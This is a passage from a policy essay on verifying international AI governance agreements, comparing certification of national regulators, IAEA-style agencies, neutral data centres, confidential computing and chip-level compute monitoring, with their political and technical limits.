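Trade restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An airline has to land its aircraft in the other country, where officials can see them, but a carmaker might use an uncertified country's AI model to write a car's software without customs officers being able to tell. Trager et al. accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development.

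The United States, whose membership matters most, would also have the weakest incentive to join. A country that imports its chips, or whose developers depend on foreign customers, would have strong reasons to seek a certificate. But members could hardly punish the United States for staying out, since they rely on its models. The US government might also refuse to let an outside body judge how it supervises its AI companies, even if American officials did all the testing.

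### An "IAEA for AI" in five phases

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. He would build it gradually, starting with work governments had already begun.

| Phase | What happens | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test new frontier models | Under way, but Britain's access to American models is voluntary |
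| 2 | The institutes share methods and information | Several governments have agreed to form a network |
| 3 | Governments agree standards at AI summits | The United States opposes new international institutions |
| 4 | The agency monitors compliance, partly by remote checks on chips | No such agency exists |
| 5 | The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres | No such agency exists |

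This sequence is attractive because no government has to accept inspectors at the start. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members didn't agree on the model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Governments may not want to wait that long for AI inspections, given how much the technology has changed since Belfield drew up the plan in 2024.

Belfield's agency would begin with national regulators but eventually monitor companies and data centres itself. To persuade countries to admit it, he proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country could not escape this pressure for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date quickly. The agreement would need few participants, since the companies that control the supply chain are concentrated in the United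 States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The threat would work well against a Gulf state that wanted to build large data centres, but not against the United States, whose cooperation the agreement needs. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. An agency without China would not ease American fears of falling behind China.

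Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether, because software is intangible and governments disagree about the danger. Belfield replies that inspectors can find the equipment used for training, and that governments need not agree about the danger in advance because early testing will produce evidence about it. That seems reasonable for the first phases, but inspections would require much more agreement than testing does.

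### Agencies that would deal with developers themselves

Other proposals give an international body access to developers from the start. In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested a body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an agency convened by the UN. The United States and China would start negotiating the agency immediately and set up an initial version by 2028.

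The best reason for such access is that a national report may arrive too late. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once the model exists, nobody can prove to another government that the developer has deleted every copy. A country that fears a rival's next model will therefore want to check the training before it finishes, without relying on the rival's regulator.

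Under Barnett's plan, each government would ban training above a set amount of computing power at home, and other countries would verify the ban. If governments could not agree on trustworthy monitoring equipment, they might have to disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the machines were off. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could also verify limits on research. Under such limits, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but not continue research to make frontier models more capable.

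An international licence would go further. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals in which a large training run could begin only after several governments had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if one government doesn't respond.

Trager and colleagues object that an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA would refer violations to the UN Security Council, which is slow and highly political. The United States and China could each veto Council action against their own companies. A national regulator that is willing to act can do so within days, as the US Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026.

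### Checks that reveal less

Both routes would be easier to accept if inspectors could confirm compliance without learning much else. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, describes the goal as checking how developers train and test their models without undermining confidentiality or competitive interests.

One method is confidential computing, which some recent AI chips support. The chip keeps data hidden while processing it, even from other software on the same machine, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. A developer and an inspector can both read a testing program in advance, run it on a model that the inspector never sees, and receive only the result.

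Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated this kind of exchange with private data from more than one organisation. Inspectors may also have sensitive information to protect, because a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that users also have to trust the company that made the chip. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China might not accept that condition.

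For more sensitive work, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre in a neutral place under the joint control of both sides. It would work as follows:

1. While a developer trains a model, its hardware records short codes calculated from the data and the model. The codes do not reveal the originals, but any later change to the originals would produce different codes.
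2. The developer later brings the original files to the neutral data centre, where software checks that they match the codes.
3. The software runs tests that both sides have approved.
4. The other side learns whether the developer complied, and nothing more.

Matching codes prove that the developer has not swapped the files, but not that it recorded all its work, so inspectors also need a way to detect unrecorded work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a data centre's network connections and captures the traffic for later checks. Harack and colleagues see a political advantage in equipment outside the AI chips because both sides can examine it thoroughly. Examining the chips that thoroughly would expose chip companies' most closely guarded design and manufacturing secrets.

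Human inspectors may notice problems that a narrow automated test would miss, but they can't be made to forget what they learn. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could report only a yes or no on each question and accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In the most sensitive cases, inspectors might have to live and work at an isolated site for years, which would presumably discourage most applicants.

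Drawing the inspectors from several countries would make it harder for one government to bias the findings. However, it would also give more governments a chance to steal the companies' secrets.

### What would work now

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures and finds that the ones most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are the least mature. Baker and colleagues also see limits in current technology. They describe six ways to check compliance, and expect the three technical ones to be open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews, and governments could start using them with fairly little preparation.

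| Check | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Equipment and records on the site | Available now, but too labour-intensive for constant monitoring |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site is doing | Available now, but cannot by itself identify AI training |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Available soon, with uncertain results |
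| Timing signals to and from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Near-term; setup and upkeep might cost under $1 million over several years |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip performs | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread widely |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only that a statement about the computing is true | Too expensive for general use |

If the estimates for chip meters are right, governments that ordered them today would wait five and a half to eight years for widespread coverage. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic about verification as a whole. They judged that countries could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, using equipment added around the chips. They expected detailed rules on AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even then.

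In cooperative settings, software can already identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, according to Ansari. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguised its work, which is the case an arms control inspector would worry about.

Better equipment would not remove every objection, because a government may accept a device that measures its computing but refuse one that can switch it off. Some designs would slow or stop a chip unless an outside authority kept renewing its licence. Ansari considers this politically speculative, because many governments would refuse to give foreigners that much power over their computers. Sharing the power among several countries might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

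### The case for going through governments

When oversight goes through governments, each government decides which of its officials see a company's secrets. It can require security clearances and exclude foreigners. It writes the licensing law, and its own courts hear the appeals. This approach would also avoid most of the conflicts with American export controls and Chinese law.

Governments may also obey a less demanding agreement for longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that countries will probably prefer agreements they can leave, since their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. If an agreement takes away too much of their sovereignty, they become more likely to break it. That is a reasonable prediction, but the freedom to leave would also make rivals less willing to slow down.

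The precedents only partly support overseeing AI companies through their governments. Involving national or regional authorities made nuclear, chemical and audit inspections easier to accept, but foreign inspectors still entered the plants or read the audit papers. Governments that now offer to run every AI test themselves are asking other countries to accept less evidence than those arrangements provided.

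### The case against

The most serious weakness of these proposals is that a government would have to enforce the rules against a company it wants to protect. Britain's decision to end the BAE investigation shows that a government can abandon enforcement when it threatens the country's other interests. In AI, the government may also be one of the company's largest customers. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspections to safety checks on a lift. People might find such a check less credible if the building's owner had done it.

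Exceptions could also put much of the AI that matters outside international oversight. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use, because they expect agreement on civilian AI to come sooner. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exceptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. The rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. A government could keep its certificate while putting a developer's most powerful model under a military contract, as long as it supervised the civilian models properly.

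National regulators may also know too little about their own companies. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report how much computing power they use, and that none has an independent technical way to verify the figures. An international auditor could therefore confirm that a regulator had collected every report without learning whether the reports were accurate. The EU's AI Office can now demand much more information from developers, but checking that information is harder.

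A good design could reduce these problems. The international body could repeat a random sample of national tests on secure hardware, which would expose a lenient regulator without sending the model abroad. It could also accept reports from whistleblowers and refuse a certificate to any country whose military exception had no limits. But each of these changes would remove some of the control that made governments favor oversight through national regulators.

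### How much evidence there is

The best statistical evidence concerns treaties in general. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This supports making market access depend on compliance. It does not show that certifying governments works better than inspecting companies, because either scheme could include trade penalties. Treaties with trade components may also succeed more often because governments attach such penalties mainly to rules they already intend to follow.

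There is no comparable evidence for AI, because no international body has audited a government's supervision of frontier developers. There also seems to be no survey asking officials in the main AI countries which kind of oversight they would accept. The claim that governments would prefer oversight that goes through them is based on precedents from other industries and on officials' public statements, which were often about proposals nobody had yet presented to them in detail.

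Governments could learn more about how this kind of oversight would work before agreeing to a treaty. Two national institutes could test the same released model separately and compare their results, or a country could invite foreign experts to audit its testing institute as ICAO audits aviation regulators. If the auditors could not judge the institute's work without seeing the company's secrets, certifying institutes would protect those secrets less well than supporters hope.
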